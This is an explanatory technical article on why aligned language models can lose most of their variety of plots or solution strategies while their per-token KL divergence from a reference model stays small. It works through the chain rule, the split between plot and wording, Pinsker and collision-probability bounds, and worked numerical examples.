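# Small per-token KL divergence and large loss of semantic diversity in aligned language models

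## What is the puzzle, and what do its terms mean?

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers of large language models use it to track how far training has moved a model from an earlier version of itself, and many add a term to the training objective to keep it small. They do this partly because they expect a model that stays close to a varied starting point to stay varied. Yet trained models tend to give a much narrower range of answers than the models they started from, in creative writing, summaries and mathematics, and a small KL divergence per token does not rule this out.

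Two hypothetical models each answer the prompt "write a short story" a hundred times. One produces dozens of different plots. The other produces a hundred differently worded stories about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter. Given the same unfinished story, the two models assign similar probabilities to the next word at most positions. After "the keeper climbed the narrow", both put most of their probability on "stairs". Their probabilities are also close for commas, pronouns and the ends of sentences. They differ sharply only at a handful of places, such as the word that introduces the main character, so the difference looks small when averaged over several hundred positions. Real pairs of models come close to each half of this description.

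### Tokens, responses and training stages

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and any response text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until it draws the token that marks the end of the response. Because the draws are random, one prompt can lead to many different responses. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the draws are. A temperature of 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values shift probability towards the most likely tokens.

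The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. *Semantic Energy* (2025), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, writes this as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $T$ the length of the response. A model therefore defines a distribution over the next token at every position and, through the product, a distribution over complete responses. Variety of plot is a feature of the distribution over complete responses. Per-token KL compares the next-token distributions.

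Developers shape these probabilities in stages. Pretraining produces the base model, which learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. For Olmo 3, an open family of models, the main collection contains 6 trillion tokens, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). A base model continues text and does not reliably treat a prompt as a request. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on instructions with matching answers. Many then apply preference training, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and updates raise the probability of responses that scored well. The reward can come from a second network that predicts human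 preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether a final mathematical answer is correct, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) describes the order SFT, DPO, RLVR for both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open family, but Olmo 3 also has a branch that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

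The term "aligned model" covers the result of any training stage after pretraining. The reference model is the model it is compared with, which can be the base model or the supervised fine-tuned one. A comparison with the fine-tuned model leaves out everything that supervised fine-tuning changed.

### KL divergence in a two-outcome case

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

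KL divergence is the average, weighted by $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under $P$ to its probability under the other distribution. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that at one point in the story only two tokens are possible, "keeper" and "captain". The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The "keeper" term is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.529. The "captain" term is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or −0.161. The sum is 0.368 nats. If the aligned model had moved only to 0.52 and 0.48, the divergence would have been 0.0008 nats. The two models in the story example are about this close at most positions.

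The order of the models matters. With the reference model first, the 0.9 and 0.1 case gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37, because the formula now weights the outcomes by how often the reference model produces them. When one model can produce outputs that the other never does, one order can give a finite value and the other infinity, as in the analysis in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026). Reverse KL puts the aligned model first and averages over its outputs, while forward KL puts the reference model first and averages over that model's outputs. Papers don't all use these names the same way, so it helps to check the formula when comparing them. For example, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls the version with the trained model first "forward KL".

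Per-token KL is the KL divergence between two next-token distributions after the same preceding text, and most reports average it over positions. Sequence KL is the KL divergence between the distributions over whole responses. It equals the expected sum of the per-token values along a response.

### The KL penalty and what people expect of it

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the historical argument for penalising KL. It begins with reinforcement learning that maximises only expected reward. If a single response has the highest reward, the optimal model under that objective produces that response every time. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is optimal, and so is producing just one of them. Better exploration does not help, and neither does a better reward function, because even if the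 reward captured human preferences perfectly, producing one response every time would still be optimal. The paper cites earlier reports of lost fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and story generation.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

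Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $\beta$ sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the reference model. The KL term is reverse KL over whole responses. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training code estimates it token by token, from the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each token that $\pi$ generates, while the reward usually arrives once, at the end. The reference is often the supervised model. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an early example, in which the penalty kept the summarising model near its supervised starting point.

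The expectation that the penalty preserves variety has a real mathematical basis. Korbak and colleagues show that the distribution that maximises $J$ is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

with $Z$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Divide the formula for one response by the formula for another and $Z$ drops out. Two responses with equal reward then keep exactly the ratio they had under the reference model. If the reference model told ten plots equally often and the reward did not favour any of them, the optimal aligned model would tell all ten equally often. Unequal rewards change the ratio by a factor of $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward, so at $\beta$ = 0.05 a reward advantage of 0.1 makes a plot about 7.4 times as likely relative to its rival as before. Whether a reward model is indifferent between plots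 is an empirical matter, and the formula cannot settle it.

Dymetman works out the case where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers. With a penalty whose coefficient $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers filtered out and the proportions among the right ones intact. This would be very good for variety, but Dymetman argues that real training tends to miss it. A network cannot represent every distribution, and when it cannot represent the filtered one, lowering $\beta$ to improve accuracy pushes the model towards a few correct outputs.

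Other papers disagree about how much protection the penalty gives. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that KL regularisation prevents "mode collapse", the loss of all but a few kinds of output. The proof shows that every option keeps a probability above zero. This is a weak guarantee, since a plot that appears once in a million stories satisfies it. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the expected-reward objective itself pushes the model towards collapse, and the penalty merely opposes that push and needs careful tuning.

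Some experimental evidence supports the hopeful view. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model trained to write database queries without a KL penalty lost policy entropy, a measure of how spread out its choices are, from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 training steps. In a second run with a small early penalty ($\beta$ = 0.005, then 0.001 from step 40 and zero from step 80), entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept improving for longer. This is evidence that a penalty can slow the concentration of a model's choices. But policy entropy does not distinguish a new way of solving a problem from a new way of phrasing the old one, so the result leaves open whether the penalty preserved different solutions.

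Some training recipes omit the penalty. The reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 has none, as Karouzos and colleagues note, so its results alone cannot show that a penalty failed.

### Variety of wording and variety of plot

Stories can differ in nearly every sentence and still share a plot. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), Xu, Jojic and colleagues gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station, and had it write 100 continuations at temperature 1. In Kafka's ending the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of the continuations resembled that. In 50 the policeman told him to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark. The sentences around these directions varied, so a count of repeated words would miss much of the repetition. Newer models show a similar split between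 varied wording and similar content. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that a score for the variety of words and short phrases rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in its final reasoning version, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They measured that distance with a network that turns sentences into vectors. These vectors are a rough proxy for plot, because two stories with different plots can have similar vectors if they share a tone and a setting.

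To talk about variety of substance one needs to group responses. A cluster is a set of responses that share a plot, a stance or a solution strategy, whatever their wording. The probability of a cluster is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses in it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the entropy of this distribution under the name semantic entropy:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x).$$

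The exponential of semantic entropy is the effective number of clusters. Ten equally common plots give a semantic entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and an effective number of 10. If 80% of the stories share one plot and two other plots account for 10% each, the semantic entropy is 0.64 nats and the effective number is about 1.9. If every story has the same plot, the semantic entropy is zero, no matter how many ways the model can tell it.

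Researchers devised semantic entropy to detect uncertainty about facts. A model that gives several incompatible answers to a question probably does not know the right one. Token entropy is a poor guide to this uncertainty because it mixes uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains. The usual rule for semantic entropy puts two answers in the same cluster when each logically implies the other. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes the procedure, which compares each new answer with the existing clusters and opens a new one if it finds no two-way implication. This rule suits short factual answers, but two stories about a lighthouse keeper and a letter hardly ever imply each other in full. Work on plots therefore needs a looser rule, and the number of clusters depends on how loose it is.

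*The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, using ten responses from each version to each of 200 questions. The base version averaged 9.26 clusters per question and a semantic entropy of 2.158 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten samples. The instruction-tuned version averaged 3.58 clusters and 0.832 nats, and all ten of its responses fell into one cluster for 28.5% of the questions, against 1% for the base version. But the experiment clusters responses by overlap in word pairs, so two differently worded answers with the same meaning count as two clusters. This probably inflates the base model's figure, and part of the measured drop may be a loss of variety in wording, not meaning.

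### Four candidate explanations

How can per-token KL divergence be low when there is a large loss of plots or strategies? Four explanations are worth testing, and more than one may be true.

The simplest explanation is length. At 0.01 nats per token, the KL divergence over a 500-token story adds up to 5 nats, and cutting ten equally likely plots down to one can take as little as 2.3 nats. If length fully explains the puzzle, the small per-token figure never conflicted with the loss of variety, and the KL divergence for the complete response would have shown that a large change was possible.

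Another possibility is that the divergence is concentrated at branching tokens, the few tokens whose choice largely determines which cluster a response falls into. Using a symmetric measure related to KL, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared base models with versions after RLVR and found almost no divergence at more than 83% of token positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied arithmetic puzzles and found that the shift in likelihood per token was 11 to 16 times larger before the first arithmetic operation than after it. An explanation based on length alone doesn't predict this pattern, because it would allow the divergence to be spread evenly along the response. Both results come from mathematical tasks, and stories may behave differently.

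The reference model may also have lost diversity before the KL divergence was measured. Fortier and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended questions and found that the responses were already very similar to one another after supervised fine-tuning, and became only modestly more similar after DPO and RLVR. A penalty that keeps a model close to such a reference can work as intended and still preserve very little diversity, because the reference has little. If this explanation is right, the KL divergence should be much larger when measured against the base model.

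Finally, KL and diversity scores may measure different things. KL counts any change in probability, so it rises if a model starts opening its stories with a friendly sentence, even if the plots stay as varied as before. A diversity score compares a model's responses with each other, not with those of an earlier model. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, makes a related argument that collapse can go unnoticed in training because reward improves, KL settles, and each response looks good when graded on its own. Bajaj does not support this with measurements. If the argument is right, we should find the same KL in some models that have kept their variety and some that have lost it.

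## How much KL divergence does it take to lose most of the variety?

Less than 1 nat over a whole story can be enough. Suppose a reference model writes one plot half the time and spreads the other half over 1,000 rarer plots. An aligned model that writes only the most common plot has a sequence KL of 0.69 nats, or 0.0014 nats per token if the story is 500 tokens long. Such figures follow from two identities, one that adds up KL divergence along a response and one that divides the total between changes of plot and changes of wording. Both hold whether the reference model is the pretrained base model or the supervised fine-tuned one.

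### Adding up the tokens

Sequence KL is the average, over the responses that the aligned model writes, of the logarithm of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Both probabilities are products over tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

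Take the term for a single position $t$. It depends only on the tokens up to and including $t$, so the later tokens drop out of its average. Hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over the token at $t$, using the aligned model's probabilities as weights. The result is the per-token KL after that text. It remains to average over the earlier text, which the aligned model also writes, and to add up the positions:

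$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the full proof. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) states the same identity for responses of random length, as an expected sum over the response. The end marker counts as a token because two models can also differ in when they stop.

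In the earlier example, the aligned model wrote "keeper" with probability 0.9 and "captain" with probability 0.1, which gave a KL of 0.368 nats. Suppose we add a second token, where the KL between the two models is 0.02 nats after "keeper" and 0.5 nats after "captain". The sequence KL averages these two values using the aligned model's probabilities for the first token, so it is 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.436 nats. The disagreement after "captain" adds only 0.05 nats because the aligned model seldom writes "captain". *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) points out that in forward KL the earlier text comes from the reference model. That model writes "captain" half the time, so the disagreement after that word would get a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1.

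Sequence KL equals the average per-token KL times the average response length, provided the per-token average is over all tokens pooled together. For example, half the responses might have 100 tokens and half 900, with the per-token values in each response adding up to 5 nats. Pooling gives 0.01 nats per token, and multiplying by the average length of 500 gives the correct 5 nats. Averaging within each response first gives rates of 0.05 and 0.0056, whose mean of 0.028 would imply nearly 14 nats.

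Per-token KL adds up over a response. *VeriCache* (2026), a paper on compressing the intermediate results that a model stores while it writes, proves that if the expected per-token KL is at least $\varepsilon$ at every position, the KL over a sequence of $T$ tokens is at least $\varepsilon T$. A total of 5 nats is large by most standards. At that level, a typical story from the aligned model is about 150 times as likely under that model as under its reference (the geometric mean of the ratio is $e^5$).

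### Dividing the total between plot and wording

The same trick works on clusters. Every response belongs to exactly one cluster, so its probability is the probability of its cluster times its probability within the cluster. Let $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ be the probabilities that the aligned and the reference model give to cluster $c$. The log-ratio of a response again splits into a sum, this time of two terms, and averaging gives

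$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) + \sum_c P(c)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid c)\big).$$

For stories, $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ measures how much the mix of plots has changed, and the sum measures how differently the two models word the same plot. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) use this identity for software agents in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*. Actions there correspond to plots here, since many different output strings can trigger the same action, such as clicking a certain button.

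Neither part can be negative, so the KL divergence between the plot distributions is at most the sequence KL. This is a case of the data-processing inequality: applying the same processing to both models' outputs, such as grouping them, cannot increase the KL divergence between them. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) derives the inequality from a standard result on sums of logarithms. It holds for any choice of clusters. Merging "the keeper finds a letter" with "the keeper finds a bottle" moves any difference in how the models divide probability between them from the plot part to the wording part, and the total stays the same.

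Mu and colleagues also point out that the wording part is zero when the trained model keeps the reference model's distribution within each group. An aligned model that changes its distribution over plots but tells each plot as its reference did therefore has a KL divergence of exactly $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$ nats. This is the minimum for a given change in plots, and the examples below use it. Real training changes the wording too, so a real aligned model would show a higher KL divergence for the same loss of variety.

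### What it costs to lose the plots

Suppose a reference model generates 100 plots equally often, and an aligned model always generates the same one of them. The cluster KL has a single term, 1 × ln(1/0.01) = ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Over a 500-token story, this is about 0.009 nats per token. Semantic entropy falls from 4.6 nats to zero, and the effective number of plots falls from 100 to 1.

The KL divergence and the lost entropy are equal here, and this is always so when the reference model's plots are equally likely. With $K$ such plots,

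$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \ln K - SE(P),$$

so cutting 100 equal plots to 10 costs ln 10, or 2.3 nats. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) uses the same quantity one token at a time. It assumes a model whose token probabilities fall off geometrically by rank, and measures how far the choice among the valid tokens at each position departs from an even one. These entropy losses add up over positions, so the effective number of valid responses shrinks by a factor at each. A loss of 0.1 nats at each of 20 positions comes to 2 nats, which leaves less than a seventh of the variety. This is variety among token sequences, though, and some of it is only wording.

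Real models seldom spread their probability evenly, and collapse takes much less KL divergence when the reference model is uneven. The model in the earlier example tells one plot half the time and each of 1,000 others with probability 0.0005. Its semantic entropy is 0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln 2,000, or 4.15 nats, which is equivalent to about 63 equally likely plots. Collapsing onto the most common plot takes ln(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats, of KL divergence and removes all 4.15 nats of entropy.

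Collapse onto a single plot produces a KL divergence of −ln $q$, where $q$ is the probability that the reference model gave that plot, however many other plots are lost. If the most common plot had half the probability and a million others shared the rest equally, the reference model would have 2,000 effective plots, but collapse onto the most common one would still produce only 0.69 nats. Collapse onto a plot with a probability of 1/2,000 would produce ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats. A KL penalty therefore discourages collapse onto an unusual story far more than collapse onto the most common one. Preference data may also push models towards common stories. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites earlier work showing that human annotators tend to favour responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct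 ones.

A model can lose most of its variety without collapsing completely. If the aligned model raises the probability of the most likely plot from 0.5 to 0.9 and keeps the other 1,000 plots in proportion, the KL divergence is 0.368 nats, the same as for "keeper" and "captain". The effective number of plots falls from 63 to 2.8. All 1,001 plots are still possible, but each rare one now appears on average once in 10,000 stories.

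The longer the response, the smaller these totals are per token. The last column of the table is for a model that works through a mathematical problem at length, with solution strategies in place of plots.

| Change in the distribution of plots | Sequence KL (nats) | Per token, 50 tokens | Per token, 500 tokens | Per token, 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal plots to one | 4.61 | 0.092 | 0.0092 | 0.00092 |
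| 100 equal plots to 10 equal plots | 2.30 | 0.046 | 0.0046 | 0.00046 |
| Favourite plot from 0.5 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.014 | 0.0014 | 0.00014 |
| Favourite plot from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.0074 | 0.00074 | 0.000074 |

These are averages, and the chain rule leaves open where along the response the cost falls.

The same KL divergence can also occur with no loss of plot variety. Suppose the reference model tells 100 plots equally often and narrates any plot in one of 100 equally likely styles. The aligned model picks plots as before but always uses the same one of those styles. The plots contribute nothing to the KL divergence, and the wording contributes ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is 0.009 per token. A developer who saw only that figure could not distinguish this model from the one that tells a single plot.

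Variety can even rise. If the reference model again has a favourite plot and the aligned model tells all 1,001 plots equally often, the effective number of plots goes from 63 to 1,001. The sequence KL is 0.685 nats, almost the same as when the aligned model tells only the favourite plot.

### When a small KL does protect variety

KL divergence does protect variety when the total over the whole response is small enough. The usual proof goes through the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any one set of responses. If it is 0.1, no plot or group of plots can be more than ten percentage points more common under one model than under the other. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance:

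$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) gives a proof that uses the data-processing inequality. Suppose we choose any set of responses and record only whether a response falls inside it, which happens with probability $p$ under one model and $q$ under the other. A short calculation shows that the KL divergence between these two-outcome distributions is at least $2(p-q)^2$. For "keeper" and "captain", this bound is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32, just under the actual 0.368. The two-outcome KL divergence cannot exceed the sequence KL, so the bound also holds for whole responses.

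Another inequality turns this distance into a limit on lost entropy. If the plot distributions of the two models are within $\varepsilon$ of each other in total variation, and there are $K$ plots, then

$$|SE(P) - SE(Q)| \le \varepsilon \ln(K-1) + h(\varepsilon),$$

where $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \ln \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$. Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, prove a more general version, for $\varepsilon$ up to $1 - 1/K$, and show that no smaller bound would do. The extreme case is a pair in which one distribution puts everything on a single outcome and the other puts $1-\varepsilon$ there and spreads $\varepsilon$ evenly over the rest.

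For a sequence KL of 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √0.01, or 0.1. With 100 plots, the other inequality then limits the loss of semantic entropy to 0.1 × ln 99 + 0.325, or 0.78 nats, so the effective number of plots can fall by a factor of 2.2 at most. This limit is slightly too high, because no pair of models reaches the limit of both inequalities at once. If a reference model tells one plot half the time and divides the rest equally among 99 others, an aligned model that raises the favourite to 0.6 is about 0.02 nats away, and the effective number of plots drops from 20 to 12. If the reference model had told the 100 plots equally often, the loss would have been 0.02 nats, or about two plots.

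This guarantee requires a very small KL divergence. Over 500 tokens, 0.02 nats is 0.00004 per token, 250 times smaller than an average of 0.01. The guarantee also weakens as the number of possible plots grows. With a million plots instead of 100, the same 0.02 nats would allow an entropy loss of up to 1.7 nats, and nobody knows how many plots are possible for an open-ended prompt.

Above 2 nats Pinsker's inequality is no use at all. Total variation can never exceed 1, and at 2 nats the right-hand side has reached 1. For a 500-token story that happens at 0.004 nats per token. Canonne recommends a less familiar result, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, which stays below 1 at any finite KL divergence:

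$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

At 4.6 nats the bound is 0.995. The model that fell from 100 equally likely plots to one is at a distance of 0.99 from its reference, so the bound is nearly exact for it. But a bound this high still allows the two models to disagree almost completely. A tighter inequality would help little, because complete collapse is possible at 4.6 nats.

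### How often two stories match

Skobelev and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on the number of plots. They measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two responses drawn independently to the same prompt match. For clusters this is the sum of the squared cluster probabilities, which is 0.01 for 100 equal plots and 1 for a single plot. They also allow partial matches, scored by any similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. For any two distributions $p$ and $q$ over responses, their theorem is

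$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

The proof treats two independent responses as one draw from a distribution over pairs. Collision probability is then an average of scores between 0 and 1, so two models' collision probabilities cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between their pair distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the pair distributions. The KL divergence for pairs is twice that for single responses, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-response KL divergence.

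The theorem requires the two responses to be independent given a fixed prompt, so it does not cover matches between answers to different prompts. Both distributions must use the same similarity measure, and the KL divergence must be between whole responses, in nats. Skobelev and colleagues intend $p$ to be a target population, such as human writers, and $q$ to be a model. Since the result holds for any pair, it also applies to an aligned model and its reference, in either order.

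The effective number of plots can also be measured as the reciprocal of collision probability, which gives more weight to common plots than the entropy-based measure does. The reference model with the favourite plot has 63 effective plots by entropy but only 4 by collisions. When it collapses, its collision probability rises from 0.25 to 1. The theorem limits this rise to at most √0.69, or 0.83, which in this case is close to the actual change of 0.75. At 0.02 nats the limit is 0.14, so a model that starts with 100 equally likely plots would keep at least 6.6 effective plots.

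The theorem's bound is uninformative when sequence KL exceeds 1 nat, because collision probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Skobelev and colleagues write the bound as the square root of the product of average length and average per-token KL, so at 0.01 nats per token it reaches 1 at an average length of 100 tokens. They acknowledge that the bound is not informative for their own experiment on computer programs, which can run to hundreds of tokens and for which they did not estimate sequence KL.

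Each response in their survey experiment is a single choice from a list, so length is not a problem. They asked four small language models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups, and compared the collision probability of the answers with that of real respondents. Then they fine-tuned the models on human answers. With the full training data, the median KL divergence from the human answers fell to between 0.012 and 0.045 nats, depending on the model and survey, and the median gap in collision probability fell to between 0.018 and 0.031. At those KL divergences, the theorem allows gaps of roughly 0.11 to 0.21. So a small KL divergence went with human-like variety, as expected when the whole response is one decision. But KL divergence only loosely predicted the size of the gap for individual pairs of question and demographic group, with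 rank correlations between 0.26 and 0.46.

The theorem limits the size of the gap but not its direction, and Skobelev and colleagues found gaps in both directions. Before fine-tuning on the surveys, three of the four models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did, by the median. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to the human level, at 0.99 to 1.10 times. For computer programs, the experiment compared the structure of 32 model-written programs per problem with that of accepted human solutions. Programs from both Gemma models were less varied than the human solutions, and programs from both Qwen models were more varied. The similarity score compares syntax trees, so two ways of laying out the same algorithm count as partly different, and the extra variety in the Qwen programs may not reflect more solution strategies.

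To explain why the direction varies, Skobelev and colleagues split the expected gap in next-token collision probability, averaged over repeated training runs, into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat q)] - C(p) = \text{variance} + \|b\|^2 + 2\, p \cdot b.$$

Here $\hat q$ is the trained model's next-token distribution, $p$ is the target and $b$ is the average error of the trained models. The variance between runs and the squared error always increase the number of matches. The last term is negative when the errors take probability away from the tokens the target favours, and it can outweigh the other two. This happens in a small network with random initial weights, which spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. In one of the artificial languages, with 1,024 tokens, such networks started with about a quarter of the target's collision probability. They were still too varied after training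 on the smallest samples, and with more data most became too repetitive.

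## Why would the divergence gather where a response commits to a direction?

The chain rule gives the total KL divergence of a response but not which tokens contribute it. For a model that exactly maximises reward minus the KL penalty, the formula for the optimal distribution over responses implies that the model departs from its reference only at tokens that affect the reward the response is likely to receive. If the reward depends only on the plot, these are the tokens that determine the plot, and later tokens add no divergence.

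### The optimum, one token at a time

The optimal model gives each response the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Let $s$ stand for the prompt and the text so far, and $sa$ for the same text with the token $a$ added. Define

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y \text{ begins with } s\big].$$

One could estimate $V(s)$ by having the reference model finish the text many times, scoring each finished response, and averaging the values of $e^{r/\beta}$. Before the first token, $V$ equals $Z$.

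The probability that a response from the optimal model begins with $s$ is the sum of the probabilities of all responses that begin that way. Every term in this sum contains the reference model's probability of writing $s$, and the remaining factors add up to $V(s)/Z$. The total is therefore $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)V(s)/Z$. The same reasoning applies to $sa$, and dividing one result by the other cancels $Z$:

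$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \frac{V(sa)}{V(s)}.$$

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) used this relation in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* to steer a base model towards a target distribution during generation. They learn an approximation to $V$ because the exact value requires a sum over every possible continuation. Zhang (2026) proves the relation for the objective with a KL penalty in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. The relation holds for plain text, where the model alone determines what comes next. It can fail for a model that uses tools with random outputs, because reweighting whole transcripts would also change the odds of those outputs.

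The earlier shift in the probability of "keeper" from 0.5 to 0.9 is optimal at $\beta$ = 0.1 if every keeper story gets 0.22 more reward than every captain story. If captain stories get a reward of 0, $V$ is 1 after "captain" and $e^{2.2}$, or 9.03, after "keeper". Before the choice, $V$ is the average of the two, 5.01. The ratio 9.03/5.01 is 1.8, and multiplying 0.5 by it gives 0.9. All continuations after "keeper" get the same reward, so $V$ stays at 9.03, and at each later token the ratio is 1 and the per-token KL is zero.

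More generally, $V(s)$ is the average of $V(sa)$ over the tokens $a$ that the reference model might write next. The two models agree at a position exactly when none of those tokens changes $V$. A comma or a pronoun usually doesn't affect the reward, so the optimal model writes it with the same probability as the reference model.

Taking logarithms shows how the reward divides among the tokens. Each token contributes $\ln V(sa) - \ln V(s)$ to the log-ratio of the two models, and these contributions sum to $r(y)/\beta - \ln Z$ over the response. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) treats each contribution as the token's share of a reward given only at the end. But *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) cautions that a final score does not by itself determine how to divide the credit. The optimal model's log-ratios give one division, which a model that is not at the optimum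 need not follow.

### One favoured plot among a hundred

Suppose the reference model writes 100 plots equally often, one of them earns 1 more reward than the others, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The favoured plot gains a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to each rival. Its share rises from 0.01 to 22,026/(22,026 + 99), or 0.996. Dymetman gives closed formulas for rewards with two values, and they apply here if the favoured plot takes the place of the correct answers. With $q$ the plot's probability under the reference model and $\Delta r$ its reward advantage,

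$$\mu = \frac{q\,e^{\Delta r/\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{\Delta r/\beta}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mu \ln\frac{\mu}{q} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-q},$$

where $\mu$ is its share under the optimal model. The KL divergence comes to 4.56 nats, just under the 4.61 for complete collapse.

If a single token chooses the plot, all 4.56 nats fall on that token. If the choice takes two tokens, such as one of ten characters followed by one of ten events, about 2.27 nats fall on the character and 2.29 on the event. The remaining tokens add no divergence in either case, whether there are 50 of them or 5,000. If the optimal model writes one of the other nine characters, it then chooses among that character's events with the same probabilities as the reference model, because those events all earn the same reward.

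The outcome depends on the size of the advantage relative to $\beta$:

| Reward advantage at $\beta$ = 0.1 | Share of the favoured plot | Effective number of plots | Sequence KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 99 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.069 | 93 | 0.077 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 12 | 2.09 |
| 1 | 0.996 | 1.05 | 4.56 |

An advantage as large as $\beta$ itself does almost no damage, whereas one five times as large removes most of the variety.

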